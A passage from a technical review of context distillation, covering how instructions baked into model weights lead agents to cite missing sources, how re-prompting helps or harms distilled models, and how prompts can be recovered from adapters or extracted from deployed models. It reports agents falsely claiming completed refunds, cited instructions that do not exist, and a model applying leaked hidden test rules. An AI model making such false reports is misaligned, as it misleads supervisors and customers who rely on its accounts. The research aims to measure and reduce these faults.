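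Keyword search is also a poor way to find the sentences at fault. Liu and colleagues searched for fifteen words, including "skill", "guide", "instruction" and "strategy". On WebShop, this search had an F1 score of about 0.05, probably because every task there is a shopping instruction, which the agent can properly mention. IdeaAnchor's filter similarly flagged the word "criterion" in normal academic use.

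Another option is to keep the document in the student's input during training and remove it only at test time. This nearly eliminates the fault, with rates between 0% and 2.2%, because the student learns to cite a document that it can see. But the student learns the procedure less well. When Liu and colleagues trained all the weights, students trained with the document solved 3.8 to 8.0 percentage points fewer tasks than students trained without it. With adapters, the gap was 11.0 to 28.8 points.

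The cause is probably that training with the document in view leaves the student little to learn. The student starts as a copy of the teacher, so given the same prompt, it already assigns about the right probabilities to the teacher's words. Most of the useful signal comes from the engineer keeping only successful runs. The student can also keep relying on the document, which is missing at test time, so the input is unlike any it trained on. Training without the document puts the procedure into the weights, but it also trains the student to cite a document it can't see.

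### Finding and removing the sentences

A large model can audit the runs and find the faulty sentences, but checking the larger model's 2,281 successful ARC runs cost about $1,200. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on audited runs from separate tasks, about 680 per benchmark, and used it to mark sentences in the remaining data.

The classifier uses two kinds of evidence. The first is how much a sentence depends on the document. For each token yₜ that the teacher wrote, the original model computes

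Δₜ = ln q( yₜ | with the document ) − ln q( yₜ | without it )

where q is the model's probability for the token, given everything before it. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.4 with the document and 0.001 without it, Δ is about 6 nats. Suppose four such tokens, "according to the skill", stand in a sentence of 24 tokens whose other gaps are zero. The average gap is only 1, so the classifier also uses the highest average over any four consecutive tokens, which is 6.

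But a document also makes good plans more likely, so a sentence like "I should ask for a photo" may have a large gap without citing anything. The classifier therefore also uses the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the last layer computes for each token, averaged over the sentence to represent what it is about. A logistic regression combines the hidden state with the two gap figures into a score, and the classifier marks any sentence whose score is above a threshold.

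On ALFWorld and WebShop, the classifier found 83% to 96% of the sentences that the full audit had flagged, and about four in five of its marks were correct. It did worse on ARC, where barely half of its marks on the small model's sentences were correct. The classifier relies mostly on the hidden states. Using them alone gave F1 scores within about 0.02 of the full classifier's, while using only the gaps cut the score on ARC from 0.63 to 0.09.

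Once the classifier has marked a sentence, the engineer can mask it or rewrite it. Masking sets the loss to zero on the sentence's tokens but leaves the text in the input, so the student still trains on the later actions in the same context. In rewriting, another model replaces the sentence with one that makes sense without the document, such as "I need to create the file" in the puzzle example. The new version must then pass a second audit and a coherence check.

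The table gives results for students with all weights trained. The first four numeric columns show the share of tasks solved without a document at test time, and the last shows how often students refer to missing sources after masking.

| Benchmark, model | Untrained | Document kept in training | Document removed | Removed, with masking | Missing sources after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 4B | 39.4% | 76.3% | 83.9% | 85.0% | 4.4% |
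| ALFWorld, 9B | 48.2% | 74.8% | 82.8% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| WebShop, 4B | 6.8% | 35.4% | 39.2% | 41.6% | 3.4% |
| WebShop, 9B | 6.6% | 43.0% | 46.8% | 47.0% | 1.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1, 4B | 2.0% | 5.3% | 13.3% | 16.8% | 1.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1, 9B | 7.0% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 10.3% |

Masking cut the references by 72.5% to 94.6%. None of the differences in success between masking and plain removal is statistically significant, so the gains in that column may be due to chance. Masking covered at most 1.21% of the small model's training tokens. When Liu and colleagues masked the same number of randomly chosen sentences on WebShop, the small model still cited missing sources in 49.4% of runs, so the improvement depended on which sentences were masked. Reducing the loss on marked sentences instead of removing it left the rate at 28.4%.

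Rewriting worked about as well overall. For the larger model's ARC runs, it cost $165 in calls to the outside model, compared with $1,378 for a full audit with rewriting, but the audits for training that classifier had cost $464. *SkillCore* (2026) similarly corrects recorded user sessions whose original environments are hard to rebuild. It removes the skill text, keeps the agent's later actions and fine-tunes on the result.

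### Compared with reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues ran other methods of training a skill into an agent on the same 274 ALFWorld tasks with the 4B model. These included SKILL0, which withdraws the skill files in stages, and Skill-SD, which shows them only to the teacher. The training hours exclude time spent generating and processing the teacher's runs.

| Method | Tasks solved | Runs citing a missing source | Training hours |
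|---|---|---|---|
| No training, skill in the prompt | 67.5% | not measured | none |
| Fine-tuning, document removed | 83.9% | 16.1% | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning with masking | 85.0% | 4.4% | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning with rewriting | 85.4% | 1.8% | 1.3 |
| SKILL0 | 81.0% | 2.9% | 19.1 |
| Skill-SD | 88.3% | 0% | 9.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, no skill | 92.0% | 0% | 5.7 |
| Masking, then reinforcement learning | 96.4% | 1.8% | 5.9 |

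Fine-tuning with masking came within nine tasks of Skill-SD in about a seventh of the time. Each figure comes from one training run. Liu and colleagues also gave Skill-SD a fixed set of skills, although the original method writes new ones as it trains. Plain reinforcement learning, which used no skill document, beat SKILL0, Skill-SD and fine-tuning alone, so ALFWorld is a weak test of whether a skill went into the weights.

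Skill-SD probably got zero because its student writes every training run without the document, so it hardly ever writes "according to the skill", and the teacher has almost no such phrases to reinforce. A result in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) fits this explanation. On TauBench, a customer service benchmark, the share of a student's runs that leaked information only its teacher had seen did not grow during training.

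Reinforcement learning does not remove the habit once fine-tuning has taught it. After 60 further training updates without a skill, models that had trained on uncorrected text still cited missing sources at 69% to 86% of their earlier rates. The reward depends on whether the agent finished the task, so a false citation does not lower it.

### What the false citation can damage

Liu and colleagues measured how often the agents cite missing text, but not whether those citations influence what the agents do. Their examples suggest that the citations often have no influence. Asked to find a laptop and look at it under a desk lamp, one student cited "the skills" as its reason for going to the desk first. The students trained on masked or rewritten text also went to the desk first, without the citation. In such cases, the citation makes the agent's log less accurate but doesn't change its behavior.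 That is still a problem for a supervisor who reads the log to learn why an agent refused a refund, because the stated reason needs to refer to something real.

Hidden text can also cause a worse kind of false report, in which a model claims to have done something it hasn't. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gave models hints that contained the steps of a solution and, in some cases, the results. On a retail customer service test, a 4B reasoning model often told the customer that an operation was complete without calling any tool, using order numbers and prices from the hint. These runs earned no reward, so a filter that keeps only successful runs would discard them. Training on every reply would teach the model to confirm refunds it had not made.

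A remembered rule might also override a visible one. If the shop trained a $50 refund limit into the agent and later wrote $75 into the prompt, the agent might keep sending $60 refunds to a human. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it. The nearest measurement is in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker. They tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In 23.3% of attempts, the model presented grading rules that exist only in the hidden tests as if they were its instructions. When they edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the model kept applying the old rule.

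*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the first of these tests and found hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous model, Kimi K3. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. The rules probably got into the weights through leaked test material, so although the case shows that a memorised rule can override a visible one, it doesn't show how often context distillation causes this.

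*Prior-as-Skill* (2026) gives a simple account of how this can happen. It studies models that judge the order of events from image frames after training has stored the usual order in their weights. The visible evidence favors the true order by e, measured in log-odds, and κ is the part of the stored preference that stays active while the frames are in view. The model's log-odds for the true order are e + κ for a usual sequence and e − κ for an unusual one, so it gets the unusual one right only if e > κ. One training method left a stored preference of 0.90 nats. If all of it stayed active, a model with 0.7 nats of evidence for an unusual order would answer wrongly. Accuracy on sequences that contradicted the stored order fell once student models had stored much of that order in the same weights that read the frames.

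### When recalling the text is the aim

Deliberative alignment trains a model to cite a policy that is not in its prompt. OpenAI argues that methods that use a specification only to label training data lose the knowledge the specification contains. Pathmanathan and Huang add that a model with all the policies in its prompt may still miss the relevant instruction.

Liu and colleagues' audit can't show whether a citation is a correct memory, because the auditor never saw the deleted document for the test runs and so counted a correctly remembered rule the same as an invented one. A second classification of the flagged passages gives a partial answer. On ALFWorld, the larger student cited a missing source in 33.9% of runs, but made an explicit claim such as "The instructions say" in only 5.1%. Most of the others used the name of a strategy from the deleted skill, so the student had at least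 remembered the name. On ARC, 37.25% of runs cited a missing source and 34.75% contained an explicit claim. Even a student that remembers a rule perfectly makes a false claim if it says the rule is in its instructions when it isn't. It could truthfully say "I was trained to send refunds above $50 to a human."

An auditor needs the deleted text to tell whether a model is recalling a rule or inventing one. The auditor can then check whether the text contains each cited rule, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The shop could also ask its agent about something the text never covered, such as a limit on gift cards, and see whether the agent makes up a rule. Liu, Wang and colleagues showed with company policies that good task performance cannot replace these checks.

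The reward in later training could also help. OpenAI's reward model is given the safety policies, so it can in principle penalize a misquotation, while ALFWorld's reward cannot. Another approach is to have the model look the rule up. In the training data for *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, a model consults a safety policy through a tool, which leaves the retrieved text in the record. The teacher can still cite something it hasn't seen. The data-cleaning instructions include an example in which the model reports the result of a policy search, and in the corrected version it proposes the search instead.

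## What happens when the prompt is put back

Suppose the online shop distills its three rules into the assistant, but nobody deletes them from the configuration file that builds each conversation. The assistant then reads rules that training has already put into its weights. An engineer might leave them in the file on purpose, thinking that repeating an instruction can't hurt.

Two studies tested putting the prompt back after distillation and got opposite results. In 2024, Bhargava and colleagues found that it often raised a distilled model's score. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues found in *When Context Returns* that it often lowered the score, and in one game the score fell below the untrained model's.

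### Applying the prompt twice

Bhargava and colleagues baked worked examples for six benchmarks into a model, then put the same examples back into its prompt. On three of the benchmarks, the re-prompted model beat the original model with the same prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 1.4 points more than the 79.6% Meta had published for Llama 3 with these examples. On ASDiv it gained 0.7 points and reached 80.2%. The re-prompted model's scores are averages over three training runs, but GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions, so a score near 80% has a sampling error of about 1.1 points. Re-prompting often brought larger gains for prompts that contained instructions.

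A simple calculation shows how a prompt could become stronger this way. In the example of the customer who wants $80 back, the unprompted model continues "I will" with "forward" 30% of the time and the prompted model does so 90% of the time, so the rules multiply the odds of "forward" by 21. Baking copies that effect into the weights. If the baked model still responds to the rules as strongly as before, putting them back multiplies the odds by 21 again, which raises the probability to 99.5%.

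### Prompt Pursuit

If re-prompting makes a baked model better, the re-prompted model can serve as the teacher for another round of baking. Bhargava and colleagues write the repetition as

θᵢ₊₁ = B(θᵢ, u)

where B is the baking procedure, u is the prompt and θᵢ are the weights after i rounds. Shrinking each round to a single training step gives a method they call Prompt Pursuit, with the loss

L(θ) = D_KL( P_θ̄( · | u ) ‖ P_θ( · ) )

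Here θ̄ is the current weights, which the algorithm treats as constants when it works out how to change θ. The teacher is therefore the student itself with the prompt put back, and it changes whenever the student does. On instruction-following tasks, this raised accuracy by 15% to 40% over the original prompted model, though Bhargava and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. It also strengthened personas, which stayed nearly constant over long conversations.

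In Prompt Pursuit, the teacher shares the student's weights, so training doesn't keep the student close to the behaviour of the original prompted model and can magnify the prompt's unwanted effects. Suppose the refund rule slightly affects refunds it shouldn't cover, and the share of $45 refunds that the assistant sends to a human rises from 10% to 15% in the first round. If each round multiplies the odds by the same factor, the share reaches 53% after five rounds.

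A moving teacher can also spoil training. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) did 1,200 training runs in which the teacher's weights moved a fraction α of the way towards the student's after every step. They tried values of α up to 0.25, where 0 is a frozen teacher and 1 corresponds to Prompt Pursuit. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose with α and then fell, and at 0.25 no task scored better than before training. The best α depended on the task. A frozen teacher was nearly the best for tool use and chemistry questions, while arithmetic in base nine gained most of its accuracy from a moving one.

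These teachers saw a worked solution to each problem instead of a fixed prompt, so the experiment doesn't refute Prompt Pursuit. But its result is consistent with Ye and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, where the student did far worse with a teacher that shared its weights than with a frozen one. An engineer who tries Prompt Pursuit should keep comparing the model with the original prompted model and stop training early.

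### Scores that fall

Wang and colleagues trained models on-policy in 14 settings, reusing the data and much of the set-up of Ye and colleagues. Eight settings used system prompts for medical questions or for judging harmful statements, four used guidance for the games Sokoban and FrozenLake, and two used general advice on solving mathematics problems. They tested each distilled model without the text and again with it, and defined the harm rate as

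harm = P( wrong with the text | right without it )

The table shows eight of the settings. The scores are percentages of correct answers or games won, averaged over the last three checkpoints.

| Task | Student | Original model, prompted | Distilled, no text | Distilled, text put back | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 |
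| Safety | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5 | 75.3 | 74.2 | 7.5 |
| Safety | Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 | 4.8 |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 | 22.1 |
| FrozenLake | Qwen3-4B | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 |
| FrozenLake | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B teacher | 10.9 | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 15.9 |

The average scores again hide many changes in individual answers. When Llama-3.2-3B got its medical prompt back, 11.7% of its answers went from right to wrong and 2.2% went from wrong to right. For Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, the figures were 9.8% and 9.7%, so its score hardly changed.

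But some harm would appear by chance, because Wang and colleagues played each board once per condition, with random sampling. If FrozenLake results with and without the text had been unrelated, the harm rate would have been 47.4%, the share of games lost with the text. The measured 41.2% is not far below that, so it mostly reflects how unpredictable the games were. The fall in the win rate from 63.8% to 52.6% is better evidence of harm, though it comes from only 128 boards.

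The system-prompt tests have no sampling noise because the model always chose its most probable token, but a small change in the input can still flip some answers. Wang and colleagues used software to optimise the system prompt for each model, and for Qwen3-8B on medical questions the result was just "You are a helpful assistant." Putting that prompt back had a harm rate of 3.7%, which is a rough baseline for the other medical figures. The 15.7% for Llama-3.2-3B is well above it.

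Some models also get distracted by any extra text, even without distillation. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on 200 questions, and its accuracy fell from 19.5% to 12.0% when retrieved passages were added. Telling the model that it could ignore the passages barely helped. Models of up to 3 billion parameters began to fail questions they could answer without a passage, at about the same rate whether the passage was the right one or a noisy one. Wang and colleagues give no harm rates for their models before distillation, so distraction could account for part of what they measured.

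That explanation can't account for all of the drop, because the same prompts had helped before training. The medical prompt raised the original Llama-3.2-3B from 60.0% to 73.2%, a gain of 13.2 points. After distillation, the same prompt lowered the model's score by 9.5 points.

### The proposed cause

Wang and colleagues sort their 14 settings into three regimes. In Regime A, which covers 8 of them, putting the text back lowers accuracy and often turns correct answers into wrong ones. They call this loss context-induced degradation. In Regime B the text still helps, which suggests that the student has learned only part of its effect. In Regime C it makes little difference.

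They attribute this to the on-policy loss, which only measures what the student does without the text. The same weights determine what the student does with the text, so each training step changes that behaviour too, but the loss doesn't measure the change. In the shop example, training makes the assistant forward the $80 refund when the rules aren't in its prompt. The loss would be just as low if the same weights made it mishandle the refund when the rules are in its prompt.

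A lack of supervision explains why the behaviour can change but not why it so often gets worse. One possibility is that the trained effect and the prompt text together push the model too far. Li, Di and colleagues (2026) report measurements in *Latent Harness* that fit this explanation. They trained a small correction to the output of every layer, with a strength that an engineer can adjust while the model runs. On 95 questions that required several tool calls, the best strength was 0.25 with the harness text in the prompt and between 0.35 and 0.70 without it. The correction also helped more without the harness text, so their effects partly overlapped. When the strength was too high, the share of runs that ended with a valid answer fell from 100% to 28%.

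The text itself can be misleading too. The Sokoban guidance includes a move sequence "for the board shown", but Wang and colleagues gave the model the same guidance for every board. The guidance still helped the original Qwen3-4B, which won 43.0% of games with it and 5.5% without it. A student that already plays well has less to gain from the general tips, and the move sequence for a different board can still mislead it.

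### No-Context Anchoring

The obvious fix is to train the student to match the teacher in both conditions. Call the student's distribution over replies q_x when it sees only the message x, and q_xc when it also sees the text c. T_c is the teacher's distribution. The combined loss is

(1 − p) · D_KL( q_x ‖ T_c ) + p · D_KL( q_xc ‖ T_c )

where p is the chance that the text is present in use. If this loss reached zero, both versions of the student would equal the teacher and therefore each other. Real training stops short of zero, and then the two versions can be close to the teacher but far apart. In the earlier example, the teacher gives "forward" and "pass" a probability of 0.495 each. Suppose the student picks "forward" 98% of the time without the rules and "pass" 98% of the time with them. Each version is 0.63 nats from the teacher, but the divergence between the two is about 4.4 nats.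 When Wang and colleagues tried this loss on Llama-3.1-8B with the medical prompt, the student learned more slowly than with any of the other losses, and its accuracy with the prompt dropped to about 66% at step 10 before recovering.

Their own method, No-Context Anchoring, compares the two versions of the student directly:

L = D_KL( q_x ‖ T_c ) + β · D_KL( sg[q_x] ‖ q_xc )

The first term is the usual on-policy loss. For the second, the student rereads its own answer with the rules in its prompt, and the loss penalises any gap between its probabilities with and without the rules. The sg stands for stop-gradient, so the algorithm treats q_x as a fixed target.

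Suppose the student gives "forward" a probability of 0.8 without the rules and 0.6 with them. The KL divergence is about 0.09 nats. Because of the stop-gradient, the second term can reduce it only by raising the 0.6. Without the stop-gradient, training could also lower the 0.8, which would undo what the student has learned. In a test, removing the stop-gradient gave about the same results as no anchoring. Reversing the KL direction in the second term did worse than no anchoring by the end of training. Anchoring adds only one pass through the model per training step because the student doesn't have to write new replies.

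The second term also limits how much the text can change the model's answers. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so Pinsker's inequality gives, for any outcome A such as a correct answer,

E_x | q_xc(A) − q_x(A) | ≤ √( ½ · E_x[ D_KL( q_x ‖ q_xc ) ] )

If the divergence averages 0.02 nats per reply, putting the text back changes the chance of a correct answer by at most ten percentage points on average. Because this limit applies only to the average, the change could be much larger for a rare message such as the hazard report.

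Anchoring lowered the harm rate in 12 of the 14 settings, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. Three of the game settings account for about two thirds of that average, and the median reduction was about 3.8 points. The best result with a system prompt came from Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions, where the harm rate fell from 15.7% to 1.6% and accuracy with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%. Accuracy without the text in context mostly stayed the same or improved slightly.

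The method clearly failed in one setting, FrozenLake with the 1.7B student and the 4B teacher. After ordinary distillation, this student had a win rate of 86.5% with the text and 73.4% without it. Anchoring pulled its behaviour with the text towards its weaker behaviour without it. The win rate with the text fell to 70.1% and the harm rate rose from 5.6% to 13.3%, while the win rate without the text improved by only 1.1 points. The harm rate also rose for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, from 7.1% to 7.5%, but that change is too small to mean much. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the anchor to how much the student has learned, which would require measuring that during training.

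Each setting had only one training run, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. The harm rate fell in all eight system-prompt settings, which is more convincing than any single number.

Anchoring also rewards the student for giving the same answer with or without the text, and one way to do that is to ignore the system prompt. Wang and colleagues would not have noticed this because they always put back the original text. It would be a problem for an operator who later edits the prompt and needs the model to respond to the changes.

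### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. Bhargava and colleagues compared the re-prompted model with the original prompted model, while Wang and colleagues mainly compared it with the distilled model without the text. But the results still conflict under the first comparison. In 10 of Wang and colleagues' 14 settings, the distilled model with the text put back scored below the original model with the same text.

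The studies also differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Bhargava and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training replies written by | Prompted model | Student |
| KL direction | Forward | Reverse |
| Weights trained | Adapter | All |
| Text | Worked examples, short instructions, personas | System prompts, game guidance, maths advice |
| Models | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 |
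| Training runs per setting | Three on the benchmarks | One |

The type of test may matter as much as any of these. If the prompt says to always be sad, a model that is sadder than the prompt asked for scores higher on a test of sadness. But on a medical exam, following "explain your reasoning" twice as strongly doesn't make an answer more correct. Checking the shop's first rule, the three-sentence limit, is like testing for sadness. An assistant that was trained on the limit and also sees it in the prompt might answer in a single sentence, which would pass every length check but help customers less.

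No experiment has isolated the cause. Zuin and colleagues varied the source of the replies, the KL direction and the teacher's rate of change in every combination, but tested their students only without the extra text. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* compares on-policy with off-policy training, but also never puts the text back. A useful experiment would use one system prompt and one model, change one row of the table at a time, and put the prompt back after each run. It would also put back an unrelated text of the same length, to separate the effect of this prompt from the effect of any added text.

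### When the visible prompt contradicts the trained one

The shop may also want to change a rule, for instance by putting a $75 refund limit in the prompt after training the assistant on a $50 limit. A customer who then asks for $60 back should get it, but the assistant was trained to send requests over $50 to a human.

The earlier odds calculation shows what could happen. Suppose the distilled assistant forwards a $60 refund request 90% of the time, while the original model without any rules forwards it 30% of the time. Adding the new $75 rule to the original model's prompt lowers its rate to 5%. If the rule changes the odds by the same factor in the distilled assistant, that assistant's rate falls only to about 52%, so it would still forward about half of these refunds.

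Nobody seems to have run this test on a distilled system prompt. The closest experiment concerns facts in documents. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about scientific papers, then changed the one fact that determined each answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly kept its old answer after the change, which they call evidence bypass. Qwen3-4B did this 20.1% of the time before training and 35.8% after on-policy distillation from a 30B teacher, although its accuracy on the unchanged papers rose from 49.0% to 52.4%.

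Both models could read the paper during training, so this wasn't context distillation. It still shows that on-policy training can make a model rely on its weights over the text in its prompt. The effect was largest on questions where, before distillation, the model already favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. In the quarter of questions where that preference was strongest, distillation increased the bypass rate by about 20 points, compared with about 5 in the weakest quarter. Context distillation creates such a preference on purpose, so the risk may be larger for a trained-in rule.

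The KL direction made some difference. With the forward KL, the bypass rate was 28.8%. It fell to 24.5% when Xu and colleagues also softened the probabilities, but that version did no better on the unchanged papers than the untrained model. These results give only an indirect reason to suspect that the KL direction also contributes to the dispute over re-prompting.

Results on other kinds of training are similar. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reports that models often fail to follow instructions that go against their training conventions, such as an order to avoid bullet points. Maiya and colleagues' trained characters also resisted users, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying a memorised test rule after the task was edited.

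Trained-in instructions don't always override visible ones. Most of the models in Xu and colleagues' experiment still changed their answers when the paper changed. Bhargava and colleagues report that baked models remain sensitive to further prompting, but they tested this with the baked text itself or with examples of other tasks. Neither contradicts the baked text, so their results don't answer the shop's question.

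Xu and colleagues trace the problem to training data in which each question comes with only one document. A model that reads the document and a model that has memorised the answer then get the same loss, so training can't favour the model that reads. They instead train on pairs of documents that support different answers to the same question, and add a term that rewards the student for preferring the answer its own document supports. This lowered the bypass rate from 35.8% to 25.9% and reduced accuracy on the unchanged papers by half a point. Across two datasets and two sizes of student, it recovered 54% to 66% of the accuracy that ordinary distillation had lost on the changed papers.

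The shop could adapt the idea by showing the student no rules in most training conversations, so that it learns the $50 limit. In the rest, both teacher and student would see a prompt with a different limit, such as $30, $75 or $120, and the student would learn that a limit in the prompt takes precedence. This would also guard against the weakness in No-Context Anchoring, since a student that ignores the system prompt would get these conversations wrong. The idea has not yet been tested for instructions.

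Only refund requests above $50 and up to $75 show which limit the assistant is following, because a $40 refund goes through under both limits and a $90 refund goes to a human under both. To test the result, the shop should write a few hundred requests in that range and compare how the distilled assistant and the original model handle them with the same new prompt.

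## Reading, changing and removing instructions held in weights

The shop could train the new $75 limit into the weights instead of overriding the trained-in $50 limit with a line in the prompt. If the rules were still in the prompt, an engineer would edit one number, and the assistant would apply the new limit in the next conversation. With the rules in the weights, the engineer has to edit the text, have the prompted model answer the training messages again, train on the new replies, and retest all three rules, because training on one rule can disturb the others.

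| Job | Text in the prompt | Separate adapter | Merged into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the limit | Open the file | Test the model, or try to recover the text | Test the model |
| Change $50 to $75 | Edit one number | Train a new adapter | Train again, from the old weights or the original ones |
| Switch the rules off | Delete the text | Unload the adapter | Go back to a saved copy of the weights |
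| Add a second set of rules | Paste in both texts | Add the two updates, which can interfere | Train in one after the other, which can erase the first |
| Move to another model | Paste in the text | Train a new adapter | Train the other model |

An operator who keeps the original text can read it and distill it again. But the text only records what the training was meant to do, and someone who downloads an adapter from a stranger may not have the text.

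### Recovering a document from an adapter

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, tried to write a skill document back from its adapter and the model the adapter belongs to. They worked with three families of adapter, which differ in whether training ever asked the model to produce the document:

- **Recitation adapters** learn to print their document after a trigger.
- **Document-bearing adapters** come from LatentSkill's hypernetwork, which first learned to write adapters that reproduce a document. One version stops there, and another goes on to train on agent behaviour.
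- **Behavioural adapters** come from context distillation. The model answers about 240 requests with the document in its prompt, and the adapter learns to give the same answers without it. Zhang and Qi's skill adapters also belong here.

The numbers in an adapter are hard to interpret directly, partly because many different pairs of matrices have the same effect. LoRA adds the product BA to a weight matrix, and for any invertible matrix M,

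(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

so two adapters can contain different numbers and behave identically. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, convert every update to one standard form and train a transformer on the result. It can predict an adapter's attributes and performance without running the model.

Swadha and colleagues also found it easy to identify a skill from the weights. Their program picked the right document for all 37 test skills from 237 candidates. Recovering the document's contents was much harder. They trained a network to turn the weights into a prompt for a writing model, but the prompt conveyed only about one bit of information about a 1,000-token document, whereas naming one of their 11,000 training skills takes about 13 bits.

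They got much further by running the adapter. Their Executing Writer attaches the adapter to its frozen base model, adds a second small adapter on top and asks the combined model to write the SKILL.md document. Training changes only the second adapter, φ, and minimises

L(φ) = − E_s [ ln P_{θ+Δ(s)+φ}( s | request ) ]

where s is a skill document, Δ(s) is its adapter and θ stands for the frozen weights. After training on thousands of skills, the writer can be attached to the adapter of a skill it has never seen.

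A judge model scored each recovered document against a checklist of the original's key instructions, marking each one as stated fully, partly or not at all. For the document-bearing adapters, the writer recovered 43.7% of the instructions when it also got keywords and similar lines retrieved using the weights. For the adapters with further behavioural training, it recovered 38.7% without those clues. With another skill's adapter attached, the two figures fell to 1.3% and 1.5%, so the recovered content came from the skill's own adapter.

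These documents are still poor copies. About 39% of their statements had no support in the original. For a skill about choosing animation tools, the writer reworded the steps, invented a second tier of them and made the document almost twice as long as the original. At this recovery rate, a reconstruction of the shop's five-step procedure for damaged parcels would contain about two of the five steps, along with some invented ones. A second judge put recovery higher, at around 60%, so the exact level is uncertain.

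Working from recitation adapters at a width of 64, the writer recovered 90% to 93% of the instructions in 41 skills from a public benchmark. On 323 tasks that depended on those skills, the recovered documents provided 85% to 91% of the originals' benefit.

The writer recovered only 1% to 2% from behavioural adapters for the same 41 skills. These adapters had learned something, because attaching them without a document restored 47% to 58% of the benefit of having the document in the prompt. But the documents written from them restored none of that benefit. This may be partly because the writer had trained only on adapters that store their text. Another writer, trained on 45 behavioural adapters, reached about 7% on eight new skills, compared with about 1% when given the wrong adapter, but it had mostly memorised its training documents.

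### Working out the rules from behaviour

For behavioural adapters, Swadha and colleagues tried an agent that needs no training. The agent, a Claude model, could have the base model or the adapted one play household games in ALFWorld, find the first step where the two differed, and ask both for their next action in a situation it described. It then wrote a skill document of up to about 800 words, which the researchers gave to the base model on 134 new games.

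| What the base model had | Games won |
|---|---|
| No skill | 25.4% |
| Skill from an agent that studied the right adapter | 58.1% |
| Skill from an agent that studied another task's adapter | 52.1% |
| Skill from an agent that read ten expert games | 58.8% |
| Skill from an agent that saw only the task description | 11.3% |
| The adapter itself, without a skill | 81.3% |

The skill from the right adapter restored 58% of the adapter's gain. With a stronger writer, five rounds of revision, and feedback on how many games each draft won, the share rose to 71%. But the same procedure without any adapter reached 75%. The adapter had learned to play the game well, and a capable agent can work out how to do that by itself.

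Writing skills from the right adapter mattered when the adapter's behaviour was arbitrary. One adapter converted commands for starting software containers into configuration files, following conventions that nobody could guess, such as a fixed project name. Skills written from it produced 21.2% exact matches, compared with none for skills written from the wrong adapter. On a ticket-sorting task with an arbitrary rule, skills from the right adapter scored 87.3%, compared with 64.5% for skills from the wrong one.

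The hardest test used two adapters, each trained on ALFWorld games with a different pointless step added. One adapter checked the inventory just before the winning move, and the other looked around after first picking something up. The agent's document stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. But the base model rarely followed the rules when given the text, so the document was more useful for auditing the adapter than for replacing it.

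The shop's $50 limit is arbitrary in the same way. Nobody could work it out by thinking about customer service, but anyone who can query the assistant could find it by asking for refunds of different sizes. If the assistant applied its limit consistently, they would need about ten requests to find any whole-dollar figure up to $1,000, halving the range each time. The hazard rule would be harder to find, because the tester would have to think of reporting a hazard.

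### Whether distillation keeps a prompt secret

Text in a prompt is poorly protected. *Just Ask* (2026) extracted system prompts from deployed models through ordinary access and concludes that current technology can't keep them secret. Moving the text into the weights removes the plain copy. *LatentSkill* presents this as a security advantage, but it didn't measure how much of the skill's text attackers could extract. It measured how well the agent still did its task during extraction attempts (70.0% on ALFWorld, compared with 48.6% for the prompted agent).

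A text trained into a commercial model has already leaked. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*, Richard Weiss recovered a long document about the model's character and ethics from Claude Opus 4.5 after noticing that the model was producing fragments of it. He did this by talking to the model, without access to its weights. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was real and had been used in training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, notes that the text was not in the system prompt. Anthropic has since published the full constitution, which is over 35,000 tokens long.

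This is consistent with the difference between the adapter families if training taught the model the document's wording as well as its effects. The constitution's training data includes material that teaches its content. The same risk applies to deliberative alignment, which trains a model to restate its policies, and to agents that name strategies from a deleted skill file.

If the shop trains only on finished replies, a customer probably couldn't recover the wording of its rules, though nobody has tested every possible attack. The customer could still learn many of the rules from the assistant's behaviour. Swadha and colleagues warn against assuming that a skill stays private when only its adapter is released. Publishing the weights gives outsiders far more ways to extract the rules than a chat window does, because they can attach a trained writer or compare the adapted model with its base.

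### Replacing one rule with another

Snell and colleagues tested whether a second round of distillation can overwrite the first. They trained a model to choose among four classification tasks by number, then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. On mixed inputs, the retrained model mostly followed the new numbers and got 70% right, compared with 81% for the prompted teacher. So the new numbering replaced the old one when the training data showed each number with inputs from every task.

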